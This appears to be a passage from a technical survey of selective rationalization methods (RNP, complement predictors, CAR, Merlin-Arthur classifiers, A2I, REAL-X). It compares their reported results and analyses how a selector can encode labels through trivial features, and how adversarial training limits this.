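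They trained on about 100,000 comments and tested against highlights from 40 undergraduates, who marked 1,089 comments. About four students read each comment, and the majority decided which words counted as an attack. In a separate change, they set the main predictor's output for an empty rationale to 0.05, on the grounds that a comment without highlights should count as harmless.

| Word-level score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
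|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| With the 0.05 default | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| With the default and the complement predictor | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Average student, against the majority of the others | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The complement predictor raised recall by nine points without lowering precision, and accuracy stayed at 95%. However, the settings were tuned to maximise F1 on separate human highlights, so the selector benefited somewhat, if indirectly, from annotation.

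Carton and colleagues were puzzled that RNP's recall was already higher than its objective would suggest, so they removed one phrase at a time from the rationales that had several. In the model without the complement predictor, 65% of the removals improved the objective, which means most of the phrases were unnecessary. But the other 35% worsened it so much that removing a phrase was harmful on average. They conclude that the selector keeps extra phrases to guard against a wrong prediction. With the complement predictor, the share of unnecessary phrases fell to 47%.

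### The results from 2019

Yu, Chang and colleagues added the complement predictor to both RNP and the introspective selector. Accuracy and the other figures are percentages, but the AskUbuntu rows give mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task and measure | RNP | RNP + complement predictor | Introspective | Introspective + complement predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full beer reviews, 10% of words: accuracy | 82.05 | 83.45 | 87.10 | 86.16 |
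| Full beer reviews, 10% of words: precision | 86.14 | 86.54 | 68.37 | 85.67 |
| Full beer reviews, 20% of words: accuracy | 83.88 | 84.25 | 87.50 | 86.86 |
| Full beer reviews, 20% of words: recall | 79.98 | 85.16 | 59.63 | 79.40 |
| Single-aspect beer reviews: rationale accuracy | 81.4 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| Single-aspect beer reviews: complement accuracy | 74.6 | 73.2 | 85.8 | 73.6 |
| Relation classification: rationale accuracy | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
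| Relation classification: complement accuracy | 36.8 | 30.9 | 56.6 | 29.1 |
| AskUbuntu: rationale ranking | 43.64 | 48.58 | 45.08 | 48.55 |
| AskUbuntu: complement ranking | 47.84 | 46.13 | 49.27 | 48.37 |

The complement predictor has its largest effect on the introspective selector. On full beer reviews, it raises the selector's precision by 17 points and recall by 20, while accuracy falls by about one point or less. The combined model has nearly the same precision and recall as plain RNP and predicts the label better. This is the best evidence for combining the two remedies. The introspective selector preserves accuracy, and the complement predictor prevents most of the damage the selector does to the rationales.

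The gains are smaller for plain RNP. Precision barely changes, while recall at 20% improves by five points. This is consistent with the penalty mainly causing the selector to include the rest of the evidence. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so a half-point difference means little.

On relation classification, both versions predict more accurately from the rationale, and the complement becomes less informative. In one example, the sentence is about four strains of avian influenza viruses that have caused human infections, and the task is to name the relation between "viruses" and "infections". RNP's rationale stops before "infections", while the combined model's includes both words.

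The AskUbuntu experiment treats finding similar questions as classifying question pairs, using only the question bodies. End-to-end training from scratch worked much worse than a three-step procedure. Yu, Chang and colleagues first trained a classifier on full texts and used it to initialise both predictors, then trained the selector with the predictors fixed, and finally trained everything together. They suggest that end-to-end training worked worse because, early in training, the selector gives almost every word a selection probability below 0.5. Sampling still picks some words during training, but at test time the model keeps only words above 0.5 and so selects none, which makes it impossible to tell from the test score when the predictor has begun to overfit.

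On question ranking, the complement predictor improved RNP's score by about five points but hardly reduced the evidence left outside the rationale. The combined model ranks questions about as well from the complement (48.37) as from the rationale (48.55), compared with 38.97 from an empty complement. Yu, Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to the short final stage of training. They also note that questions contain more informative words than the selector can include.

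### How much evidence stays outside

On the single-aspect beer reviews, the penalty lowered the introspective model's complement accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%. An empty complement gives 51.3%, about chance, so the penalty removed only about a third of the excess over that baseline. The resulting accuracy is close to the 74.6% that RNP had without any penalty.

The swamp-water review is an example. The combined model selects "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which are all sensible, but the complement still includes "washed out yellow color", "like swamp water" and "no head". A reader could easily guess from the complement alone that the review is negative.

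The limit of about eight words explains part of this. The hinge term may also have fallen to zero, because the combined model's rationale is 11.7 points more accurate than its complement, which would already satisfy a margin of ten points. Finally, the gaps left by the removed words may reveal the label. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but running a new predictor on the complement with the gaps closed would test the last one.

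For the models with a complement penalty, Yu, Chang and colleagues report the accuracy of the complement predictor trained alongside the selector. The selector was being trained to lower that accuracy at the same time. A new predictor trained after the selections were final might be more accurate, so the true complement accuracy could be higher than 73.6%.

They also asked two people who hadn't written the paper to read single-aspect reviews with the rationale replaced by asterisks. The readers first had to guess the sentiment, then say whether the remaining text was enough to tell or they had been guessing. Asking for the label first discouraged them from choosing "unknown" just to save time.

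| Reviews with the rationale hidden | RNP | Introspective + complement predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "unknown" (%) | 43.5 | 54.0 |
| Sentiment guessed correctly, all reviews (%) | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Sentiment guessed correctly, excluding "unknown" (%) | 69.0 | 66.3 |

The combined model left readers with less evidence, and the difference in "unknown" answers is statistically significant. But the study compares RNP with a model that has both remedies, so it cannot show what the complement predictor contributed. The judgement was also quite subjective. On a subset of 50 reviews, the two readers agreed about "unknown" 76% of the time, compared with about 50% if each had chosen it at random for half the reviews.

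On this model's complements, people were right 58.0% of the time and the complement predictor was right 73.6% of the time. The predictor had trained on 12,000 reviews and could pick up faint patterns in the wording or in the position of the gaps that a person reading text with asterisks in those gaps would miss. A human check like this can show that obvious evidence is gone, but it is a weak test for codes.

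### Later comparisons with RNP

Three later papers used the three-player model as a baseline for their own methods. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared it with A2R, and Chang and colleagues used it in their work on invariant rationales. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) compares it with a model that selects several passages per text, one for each topic. The table gives rationale F1 scores. All these versions of the three-player model use an ordinary selector.

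| Paper and task | RNP | RNP + complement predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues: beer appearance | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues: beer aroma | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues: beer palate | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues: movie reviews | 24.1 | 28.0 |
| Chang and colleagues: beer appearance, 10 / 20 / 30 words | 8.1 / 12.3 / 29.3 | 9.5 / 14.5 / 14.0 |
| Chang and colleagues: beer aroma, 10 / 20 / 30 words | 20.3 / 34.3 / 48.0 | 32.6 / 35.8 / 39.7 |
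| Chang and colleagues: beer palate, 10 / 20 / 30 words | 21.4 / 21.6 / 24.5 | 10.7 / 22.6 / 28.2 |
| Antognini and Faltings: Amazon reviews, 30 words | 23.8 | 36.0 |
| Antognini and Faltings: beer, average of five aspects, 10 / 20 words | 23.2 / 24.9 | 18.6 / 25.0 |

The beer results are disappointing. In the A2R paper, the model with a complement predictor is within a point of RNP on two aspects and clearly worse on the third. In the other two papers, it does better than RNP in some settings and worse in others, with no obvious pattern.

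Penalising leftover evidence works better on movie and Amazon reviews, probably because it helps most where the evidence is spread out. Annotators highlighted many short phrases in the movie reviews, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues note that each is often highly predictive by itself. In the Amazon reviews, the correct answer is the first 50 words after "pros:" or "cons:", which tend to be a list of separate points. The personal-attack comments are similar when they contain several insults. In a beer review, a single sentence usually covers the whole aspect, so a selector that has found it has little left to collect.

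On the Amazon reviews, the better rationales came with lower accuracy, 70.0% against RNP's 75.5%. Antognini and Faltings point out that the most accurate baselines in this test produced the worst rationales. In their results, the combined introspective model fits this pattern, with an accuracy of 75.2% but an F1 of only 16.2. On beer reviews with 10 selected words, its F1 was well above RNP's for appearance (34.4 against 18.5) but far below it for the overall rating (7.4 against 37.8), and it averaged 14.3 over the five aspects. Its accuracy, which was close to RNP's on the Amazon reviews, was lower here, at 80.9% against 84.4%.

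Antognini and Faltings attribute these failures to the instability of the policy gradient, which is a plausible explanation. In their tests and in those of Chang and colleagues, the three-player models used the policy gradient while RNP used the straight-through technique, so the models differed in training method as well as in the penalty. A fair test would train both in the same way, as the 2019 experiments did.

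### Words that only correlate with the label

The complement predictor doesn't distinguish between the reason for a label and anything else that predicts it. Yu, Chang and colleagues found an example in their relation task. A sentence describes someone who spent a year working for a software company to pay off college loans, and the task is to name the relation between "software" and "company". Those two words should be enough, but the combined model also selects "working for" and "loans". They suggest that words like "working" may correlate with a relation in this dataset, and accept that the model will then include them in the rationale.

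The toy example of Chang and colleagues shows how strong this pull can be. Three pieces of text predict the label equally well, but only one causes it. Selecting the true cause gives a loss of 0.325 nats. The complement contains the other two, and either is enough to bring its loss down to 0.325 as well. The correct selection therefore has a penalty of at least $h$, as does a rationale made of punctuation. The selector can lower the penalty only by also selecting text that does not cause the label.

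Chang and colleagues expected the three-player model to select all the punctuation they had added to their movie reviews, but they didn't run it. Because the penalty is a hinge, the outcome depends on the margin $h$. If the complement predictor sees only a single mark that matches the label 80% of the time, its loss is 0.500 nats, and the selector incurs no penalty as long as its own loss plus $h$ is no more than that. But Chang and colleagues added a mark to every sentence. If each mark is drawn separately, the marks in a long review together nearly determine the label, so the prediction holds for almost any margin.

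Their beer experiment, which deliberately used training reviews with correlated ratings, offers some evidence. When the model with a complement predictor selected 30 words for appearance, only 12.6% of them were in the annotated text. About 18% of all the words in a review are in the annotated text, so random selection would have scored higher, and the selector must have been choosing text about other aspects. RNP had the same problem at 10 and 20 words. The complement predictor raised accuracy in eight of the nine settings, as one would expect if it was helping the selector gather more correlated text.

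Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, draw a different lesson from the complement. They drop the reward for predicting from the rationale and judge a selection only by what its removal does. The selector maximises

$$D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid Z^c)\big),$$

the change in the predicted label when the rationale disappears from the text. If a sentence about appearance is the only cause of the appearance label, removing a correlated sentence about taste changes nothing, because the sentence about appearance is still there. The taste sentence then earns no more credit than a full stop. Under RNP's objective it would earn some, and the selector could settle on it.

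The argument works when the selector must choose between the appearance sentence and the taste sentence. Once the appearance sentence is in the rationale, the taste sentence is the best clue left in the complement, so moving it into the rationale too increases the divergence. Only the sparsity target prevents this, and a target that allows too much text makes the selector favour correlated words again. The argument also assumes that correlated text is linked to the label only through the label's cause, so it doesn't cover text that the label influences, which is one of the three pieces in the toy example.

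At about 10% sparsity, the method raised RNP's F1 from 60.0 to 65.7 on beer appearance, from 43.5 to 68.1 on aroma and from 52.4 to 63.5 on palate. RNP's aroma score had a standard deviation of 21.7 over five runs, so failed runs probably account for much of the aroma gain. The gains on the three hotel tasks were 1.0 to 3.2 points. Liu and colleagues did not include the three-player model in these comparisons.

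This model's predictor is trained on full texts and on complements (the text left outside the rationale), but never on rationales, so it cannot learn a code from the selected words. However, the model therefore has no predictor trained to work from the rationale alone, and it loses RNP's guarantee that unselected words cannot affect the prediction.

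## Adding a selector that argues for the wrong label

A complement predictor looks for evidence outside the rationale. Other methods test the rationale itself by adding a second selector that learns to make the predictor give the wrong label.

In the punctuation code, a full stop means positive and a comma means negative. Every negative review also contains a full stop, so the opposing selector can pick that and make the predictor label the review positive. This strategy fails when the predictor relies on real evidence. If the predictor has learned that "lovely" means positive, the opposing selector needs a negative review containing "lovely", and the earlier example has none.

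The opposing selector also changes what the predictor learns. RNP's predictor receives full stops only from positive reviews, so it learns to predict positive with certainty when it receives one. If it also receives full stops from negative reviews, with their true label, its best prediction is a probability of 0.5, the actual share of positive reviews among those that contain a full stop. The opposing selector thus removes the difference in probabilities that Puli and colleagues call encoding.

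### CAR and its six players

Chang, Zhang and colleagues built such a game in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), a year before their work on invariant rationales. Their method, CAR (class-wise adversarial rationalization), lists pros and cons separately. The user names a label, and the model selects the text that best supports it, whether or not the label is correct.

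The game for the positive label has three networks. A factual selector works on positive reviews, and a counterfactual selector works on negative ones. Each selects text that should look like evidence for a positive label. A discriminator, which takes the predictor's place, receives one of these selections and estimates the probability $d$ that it came from a positive review. It minimises

$$-P(Y{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(Z^f)\mid Y{=}1\big] - P(Y{=}0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-d(Z^c))\mid Y{=}0\big],$$

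where $Z^f$ is the factual rationale and $Z^c$ here is the counterfactual one, not the complement. In the version that Chang and colleagues trained, each selector simply maximises the average $d$ for its own selections, subject to limits on length and continuity. Three more networks play the same game for the negative label.

Their equilibrium result treats a text as an unordered collection of words. It assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class, and that the selectors also choose each word independently. The counterfactual selector's best strategy is then to copy the factual one. For each word $i$, it matches the factual selector's frequency as far as the negative reviews allow:

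$$P(i \in Z^c \mid Y{=}0) = \min\big\{P(i \in Z^f \mid Y{=}1),\ P(i \in X \mid Y{=}0)\big\}.$$

Suppose "delicious" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and the two classes are equally common. If the factual selector keeps the full stop in every positive review, its opponent does the same in every negative review, and $d$ is 0.5. If the factual selector instead keeps "delicious" when it appears and nothing otherwise, the opponent can match it in only 5% of negative reviews. The discriminator then gives "delicious" a probability of 0.89 and an empty selection 0.39, so the factual selector's average score is 0.59.

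The factual selector therefore does best with words that are more common in its own class. Chang and colleagues conclude that CAR will not degenerate. In their proof, adding a full stop leaves the score unchanged, so only the length limit keeps punctuation out.

Real text doesn't satisfy the proof's assumptions. The meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it, and a selector chooses words based on the whole review. The proof also ignores word order, so it doesn't cover a code that signals the label through the positions of the selected words. The opposing selector could copy such a code, since every text has a first and last word, but only if it learns to do so during training.

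In practice, one network serves as both the factual and counterfactual selector for a label, and it takes the true label as an input that determines which role it plays. The true label isn't available for new reviews, so the model always uses the factual role for them. Chang and colleagues justify this by noting that both roles follow the same strategy at equilibrium.

### CAR's results and the trouble with aroma

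The Amazon experiments used two- and four-star reviews of books and electronics, because these often contain both praise and complaints. The first 100 tokens after "pros:" and "cons:" served as the correct rationales for scoring. CAR was compared with RNP and with a post-hoc method that trains one selector per label to raise that label's score in a fixed full-text classifier. The table gives rationale F1 for the correct label, with about 20% of the text selected in the Amazon reviews and 10–12% in the beer reviews.

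| Rationale F1 | RNP | Post-hoc selectors | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| Beer appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

Chang and colleagues also report that CAR got the best results on the hotel reviews. They tried several settings for every method and reported the best score on the annotated reviews, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

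When selecting text for the opposite label on Amazon, CAR was slightly more precise than the post-hoc method (72.2% against 70.2% on books, and 76.4% against 72.6% on electronics). Its F1 was lower because it selected less text.

CAR does much worse on aroma, scoring 17 points below RNP. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotated aroma passages often mix praise and complaint. CAR selects only the part that supports the named label, which lowers recall. If that part is too short to meet the sparsity target, CAR also selects words of the right sentiment about another aspect, which lowers precision.

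A test with paid online workers supports this explanation. The workers saw only the selected words of 100 reviews per aspect and had to guess both the sentiment and the aspect.

| Correct guesses (%) | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from RNP's rationale | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| Sentiment, from CAR's rationale | 85 | 81 | 85 |
| Aspect, from RNP's rationale | 72 | 70 | 80 |
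| Aspect, from CAR's rationale | 72 | 48 | 75 |

CAR's rationales made the sentiment clearer for all three aspects, but on aroma the workers could identify the aspect less than half the time. CAR's selectors have to select their quota of text for both labels, even when a review contains no evidence for one of them. In an example about appearance, the factual selection is "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", which is good evidence. The counterfactual selection, "really light body like water", comes from the part of the review about how the beer feels in the mouth.

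### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

CAR's theorem describes an ideal equilibrium, so it can't be used to determine how informative a particular trained model's rationales are. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) derive a bound on this informativeness from two error rates measurable on test data. The name "Merlin-Arthur" comes from complexity theory, where Merlin supplies proofs and Arthur checks them.

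Arthur is the predictor, and Merlin is a helpful selector trained to make Arthur's predictions correct. The method adds a hostile selector, Morgana, which is trained to make them wrong. Arthur doesn't know which of the two made a selection, and can answer "don't know". Without that option, Arthur would have to give the full stop some label, and Morgana could then cause wrong predictions by selecting the full stop in reviews with the other label.

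The predictor minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

$$(1-\gamma)\big[-\log \hat p(Y \mid Z)\big] + \gamma\big[-\log\big(\hat p(Y \mid Z') + \hat p(\text{don't know} \mid Z')\big)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the helpful selection and $Z'$ is the hostile one. The experiments set $\gamma$ above 0.5, which gives more weight to resisting the hostile selector. With the punctuation code and $\gamma = 0.67$, the predictor does best to give the full stop only a 0.33 probability of meaning positive. The helpful selector's loss on the code is then about 1.1 nats, so it has a strong reason to find something better.

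Completeness is the share of texts that the predictor labels correctly from the helpful selection. Soundness is the share for which the hostile selection fails to produce the wrong label. Wäldchen and colleagues measure both in each class and use the value from the worse class. The corresponding error rates are $\epsilon_c$ for completeness and $\epsilon_s$ for soundness.

### What the two error rates guarantee

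The bound concerns what can be called feature precision, which is different from overlap with human annotations. For any given text, we can look at every text that contains the features in its helpful selection and calculate the share that has the same label as the given text. Feature precision is the average of these shares. For the punctuation code, it is 0.5. It is hard to measure directly in a large collection of long texts, because a selection long enough to be informative will probably occur only once.

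For two classes, the guarantee is

$$\text{feature precision} \geq 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{r}{(1-\epsilon_c) + r/B}, \qquad r = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, $\kappa$ describes the data, and $\alpha$ describes the strength of the hostile selector. If all three are 1 and both error rates, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$, are 5%, feature precision is at least 0.90, and the selected features provide at least 0.53 bits of the one bit needed to determine the label. If the predictor instead follows the punctuation code, $\epsilon_c$ is 0 and $\epsilon_s$ is 1, and the bound is 0.5, which equals the actual precision.

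The proof starts with all the features that the helpful selector uses successfully for positive texts. Together they cover at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_c$ of the positive texts. They can appear in only a few negative texts, because a strong hostile selector would find them there and cause errors. The features therefore indicate a positive label as a group.

A group of features can be informative even if no single feature is. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 pictures. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures that each show a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. If the helpful selector shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, it succeeds in 12 of the 14 pictures, and the hostile selector can exploit only the other two. Yet each fish appears once in each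 class, so its feature precision is 0.5.

$\kappa$, the asymmetric feature correlation, measures how far a set of features can be spread out in one class and concentrated in the other. For the fish and fruit, $\kappa$ is 6, which lowers the bound to 0.36. With 5% error rates, a $\kappa$ of 6 would lower the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.71, and a $\kappa$ of 20 would lower it to 0.44, which is worse than random guessing.

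Nobody can currently compute $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset. It can't exceed the number of possible selections per text, but that limit is usually too high to help. If a selector picks one block of ten consecutive words from a 100-word review, the limit is 91. With $\kappa = 91$ and $\epsilon_c$ at 5%, a guarantee of 0.90 would require the hostile selector to succeed in fewer than one review in 1,800. If the selector can pick any ten words, the limit is about $10^{13}$. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that a helpful selector would struggle to find features that exploit a large $\kappa$, since it has to learn them from training data and use them on new texts.

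The other unknown, $\alpha$, compares how often the two selectors succeed on texts that contain a feature the helpful selector uses. If the hostile selector succeeds half as often, $\alpha$ is 0.5, which weakens the bound as much as doubling $\kappa$. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large when the hostile selector uses an algorithm at least as powerful as the helpful selector's. They also give a contrived example in which the hostile selector would have to solve an NP-hard problem to find the same features.

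A second theorem assumes a perfect hostile selector and does not depend on $\kappa$ or $\alpha$. If the predictor fails on a share $\epsilon$ of the data, the selected features fully determine the class on a subset containing the remaining $1-\epsilon$. For the fish and fruit, that subset is the 12 pictures with a single item. A perfect hostile selector is realistic for small tables of data, because with 14 attributes and seven shown, there are only 3,432 selections to try.

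A hostile selector can also expose a code that complement control misses. In the example with three coin flips, the helpful selector shows $a$ or $b$ but hides $c$, which decides between them. A hostile selector can show either $a$ or $b$, and in 55% of cases at least one of them has the wrong value. If the helpful selector also shows $c$, and the predictor answers "don't know" to any pair that doesn't fit, the hostile selector succeeds in only 10% of cases. The bound doesn't cover this example because it assumes that the full input determines the label.

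### Experiments without text

Wäldchen and colleagues tested their method on census records and handwritten digits. They designed the census experiment to encourage a code. The predictor had to identify men from a single attribute per person, and the helpful selector was penalized for showing the "sex" attribute.

When the predictor's loss did not include the hostile selector, the helpful selector hid "sex" but signalled it by showing education for men and weekly working hours for women. With $\gamma = 0.67$, it went back to showing "sex" despite the penalty. A heavier penalty made it hide "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45%.

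They had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they restored these attributes, the model reached 71% completeness under the heavier penalty, mostly by showing the relationship attribute. The bound allows this because that attribute does indicate sex. An opposing selector removes correlations that the selection creates, but not those already in the data.

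On the digits, they could check feature precision by counting the images that share a small selected feature. One feature taken from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The measured precision never fell below the bound calculated by assuming that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are moderate. The two were close when the selector could show many pixels, but the bound was far below the measured precision for very small selections, partly because the predictor then tended to stop identifying one of the two digits.

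In a test with five digits, the error rate without the hostile selector stayed low even when the selected pixels were almost meaningless. Adding the hostile selector reduced the measured amount of code to zero but raised the error rate for small selections. Training can also be unstable. When the predictor resists every attack, a hostile neural network has little to learn from and can diverge, so one version instead searches for the best attack on each image. A version with one selector per class, closer to CAR's design, was much less stable.

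### A2I: attacking the predictor during training

A2I (attack to inspection and instruction) applies the idea to ordinary RNP. Liu and colleagues propose it in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, which also argues that a selector can create correlations in clean data. A2I adds one network, the attacker, which selects words from the same review. The predictor has no "don't know" option, so it learns to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker selects.

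Training alternates between two updates. In the first, the selector and predictor minimise

$$\min_{\theta_s,\theta_p} \text{CE}\big(Y, \hat p(Z)\big) + \min_{\theta_p} \text{CE}\big([0.5, 0.5], \hat p(Z_A)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $Z_A$ is the attacker's selection. The second term affects only the predictor. In the second update, the selector and predictor stay fixed while the attacker minimises $\text{CE}(1-Y, \hat p(Z_A))$, the loss for the wrong label. With more than two classes, the program picks a wrong class at random for each attack, and the predictor learns to give all classes equal probability.

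The attacker has a length penalty but no continuity penalty, because Liu and colleagues expect trivial patterns to be scattered. After training, the model predicts without the attacker, in the same way as RNP.

The main experiments used GRUs (gated recurrent units), a type of recurrent network. On beer appearance at about 10% sparsity, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8, precision from 69.3% to 78.3%, and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%.

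| Rationale F1 | RNP | RNP + A2I |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, 10 / 20 / 30% of words | 48.8 / 72.1 / 65.7 | 57.8 / 76.2 / 73.3 |
| Beer aroma, 10 / 20 / 30% of words | 63.7 / 49.8 / 52.0 | 66.6 / 54.5 / 57.0 |
| Beer palate, 10 / 20 / 30% of words | 58.7 / 58.8 / 41.5 | 62.0 / 59.7 / 43.7 |
| Hotel location, 10% of words | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service, 10% of words | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness, 10% of words | 31.6 | 36.4 |

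Liu and colleagues also added A2I to FR, a stronger variant of RNP. This raised F1 in all 12 settings, though some gains were tiny (57.1 to 57.3 on hotel location).

Every text run used the same random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that improvements in 12 settings can't be luck. The consistency is some evidence, but the settings share a seed, much of their data and their code, so they aren't 12 independent trials. Single runs of RNP can also be very unreliable. Its scores on aroma varied widely in the 2024 experiments, so a three-point gain on aroma from one run means little. The hotel comparison is also weaker because its RNP figures come from the earlier FR paper.

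In the graph experiments, the model selects some of a graph's nodes, and the correct selection is the small pattern that determines the graph's class. These experiments used five seeds.

| Rationale F1 (standard deviation) | BA2Motifs | GOODMotif |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 36.4 (3.8) | 43.2 (3.6) |
| RNP + A2I | 40.0 (2.5) | 44.6 (2.5) |
| FR | 39.6 (5.2) | 44.3 (3.6) |
| FR + A2I | 42.3 (3.0) | 46.1 (3.9) |

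A2I does better in all four comparisons, but the differences are small given only five runs. The largest, 3.6 points, is less than twice its standard error of about 2.0.

### Attack success

Liu and colleagues also report how often the attacker makes the predictor give the wrong label. For plain RNP, they trained an attacker alongside the model without letting it influence the predictor, and it often succeeded on all three beer aspects. With A2I, the success rate fell to about 50%. Neutral text would produce the same rate, since a predictor choosing between two labels is wrong about half the time on uninformative text.

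The paper takes the high rate for RNP as a sign that its predictor had learned trivial patterns. But an attacker could also succeed by selecting a real complaint from a positive review, perhaps about another aspect of the beer. To tell which happened, someone would have to read what the attacker selected.

The 50% figure also depends on the attacker. It comes from the same attacker that the predictor had learned to resist, and the predictor may still be vulnerable to others. A new attacker trained from scratch against the finished predictor would be a harder test. The Merlin-Arthur bound accounts for this dependence through $\alpha$, since a low error rate is less meaningful when the opponent is weak.

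### Reviews with both praise and complaint

The approach assumes that evidence for the wrong label is hard to find, which is not true of a review that praises a beer's colour but complains about its head. If the review is negative overall, the attacker can select the praise, and A2I then trains the predictor to treat real evidence as noise.

Liu and colleagues reply that this can help. When the task is to predict the appearance rating, the attacker may select a complaint about taste from a positive review. The predictor learns to treat the complaint as neutral, so the selector has less reason to choose remarks about taste. The same could happen with weak sentiment that differs in style from the strong sentiment behind the label. The argument is reasonable for off-topic remarks, but it doesn't cover praise and complaints of similar strength about the same aspect.

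For that case they have a calculation. Suppose some praise appears in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and $P_2$ of negative ones, with $P_1 \geq P_2$. The selector picks it from the positive reviews, where the predictor's target is 1, and the attacker picks it from the negative reviews, where the target is 0.5. The predictor's confidence that the praise means positive then settles at

$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2P_1 + 2P_2},$$

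which is never below 0.75. Liu and colleagues conclude that the predictor still reads the praise correctly even in the worst case.

The worst case is $P_1 = P_2$, where the praise is equally common in both classes and gives no information about the label. A full stop that appears in every review also has $P_1 = P_2$, so the formula gives it the same 0.75.

| Selected text | Positive reviews containing it | Negative reviews containing it | Probability that such a review is positive | A2I predictor's confidence |
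|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Praise for the colour | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Full stop | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The confidence is always halfway between the true probability and 1, and the same calculation applies to the punctuation code. The 0.75 is therefore not proof that A2I separates evidence from encoding.

Under A2I, selecting "lovely" has a loss of 0, while the punctuation code's loss rises from 0 to 0.288 nats, so training still favors the good evidence. This advantage can disappear when the evidence is weaker. In the earlier case where the best single word agrees with the label 90% of the time, selecting that word under A2I has a loss of about 0.331 nats, so the code is still the better choice. If the predictor learned the true label for the attacker's selections instead of 50/50, the word would be the better choice, with a loss of about 0.351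 nats compared with 0.693 for the code.

The measured attack rates are more encouraging than this calculation. A predictor that gave the positive label a 75% probability when shown a full stop would still predict positive every time, so an attacker that used the code would succeed almost every time. The attacker succeeded only about half the time on the beer reviews, so either the trained predictor had no such code or the attacker failed to find it.

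## Limiting what the predictor can learn from the selector

The punctuation code works only if the selector's choice of mark depends on the label and the predictor has learned which label each mark stands for. A2I tries to undo what the predictor has learned by attacking the predictor, so it works only as well as its attacker. Other methods change the training itself.

Two of the methods rule out part of the problem by design. REAL-X never trains its predictor on the selector's choices, so the predictor can't learn a code from them. SUWR prevents the selector from basing a choice on anything it doesn't show the predictor. The other methods still train the predictor on the selector's output, so it could learn a code, but they make this less likely.

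### A predictor trained on random selections

Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X in the same paper as their lemmas on encoding. For every training example, the program draws a random mask $R$ that keeps each feature with probability 0.5, and the predictor learns to predict the label from whatever remains. The selector produces its own mask $M$ for the same example, and the predictor's loss on that mask trains only the selector:

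$$\text{predictor:}\quad \min\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(Y \mid R \odot X)\big]$$

$$\text{selector:}\quad \min\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(Y \mid M \odot X) + \lambda \textstyle\sum_i m_i\big]$$

Both networks update on every batch by default. Fully training the predictor before training the selector against it gave almost the same results on the paper's artificial datasets.

A random mask contains no information about the label, so when a well-trained predictor receives only a full stop, its predicted probability of a positive label is the share of positive reviews among all reviews with a full stop in that position. In the punctuation example this share is 0.5, so the code gives a loss of 0.693 nats, while the sentiment word gives a loss of 0.

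In the digit experiment, Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with a control, BASE-X, which uses the same gradient method and length penalty but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The last column uses their separate classifier, which could not have learned any of the codes.

| Accuracy on digits (%) | Model's own predictor | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
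| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X must come mainly from how the predictor is trained, since little else differs. REAL-X still loses seven points when the classifier changes, perhaps because its selector has learned to exploit its predictor's errors.

The separate classifier also learned from random masks, which gives REAL-X an advantage in this test. In a more independent check from the chest X-ray study, two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected squares were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). The squares that REAL-X selected lay around the margins of the heart, where a doctor would measure its width.

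REAL-X also selected the control flow feature in every case on all three artificial datasets, while L2X and INVASE often left it out. On the first dataset, though, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

### What the REAL-X selector can still hide

Training the predictor separately doesn't stop the selector from choosing evidence to fit the label. In the example with three coin flips, $c$ decides whether the label follows $a$ or $b$. A REAL-X predictor that receives only $a=1$ assigns label 1 a probability of 0.7. But the selector has all three features, so it can work out the more likely label and pass on whichever of $a$ and $b$ has that value.

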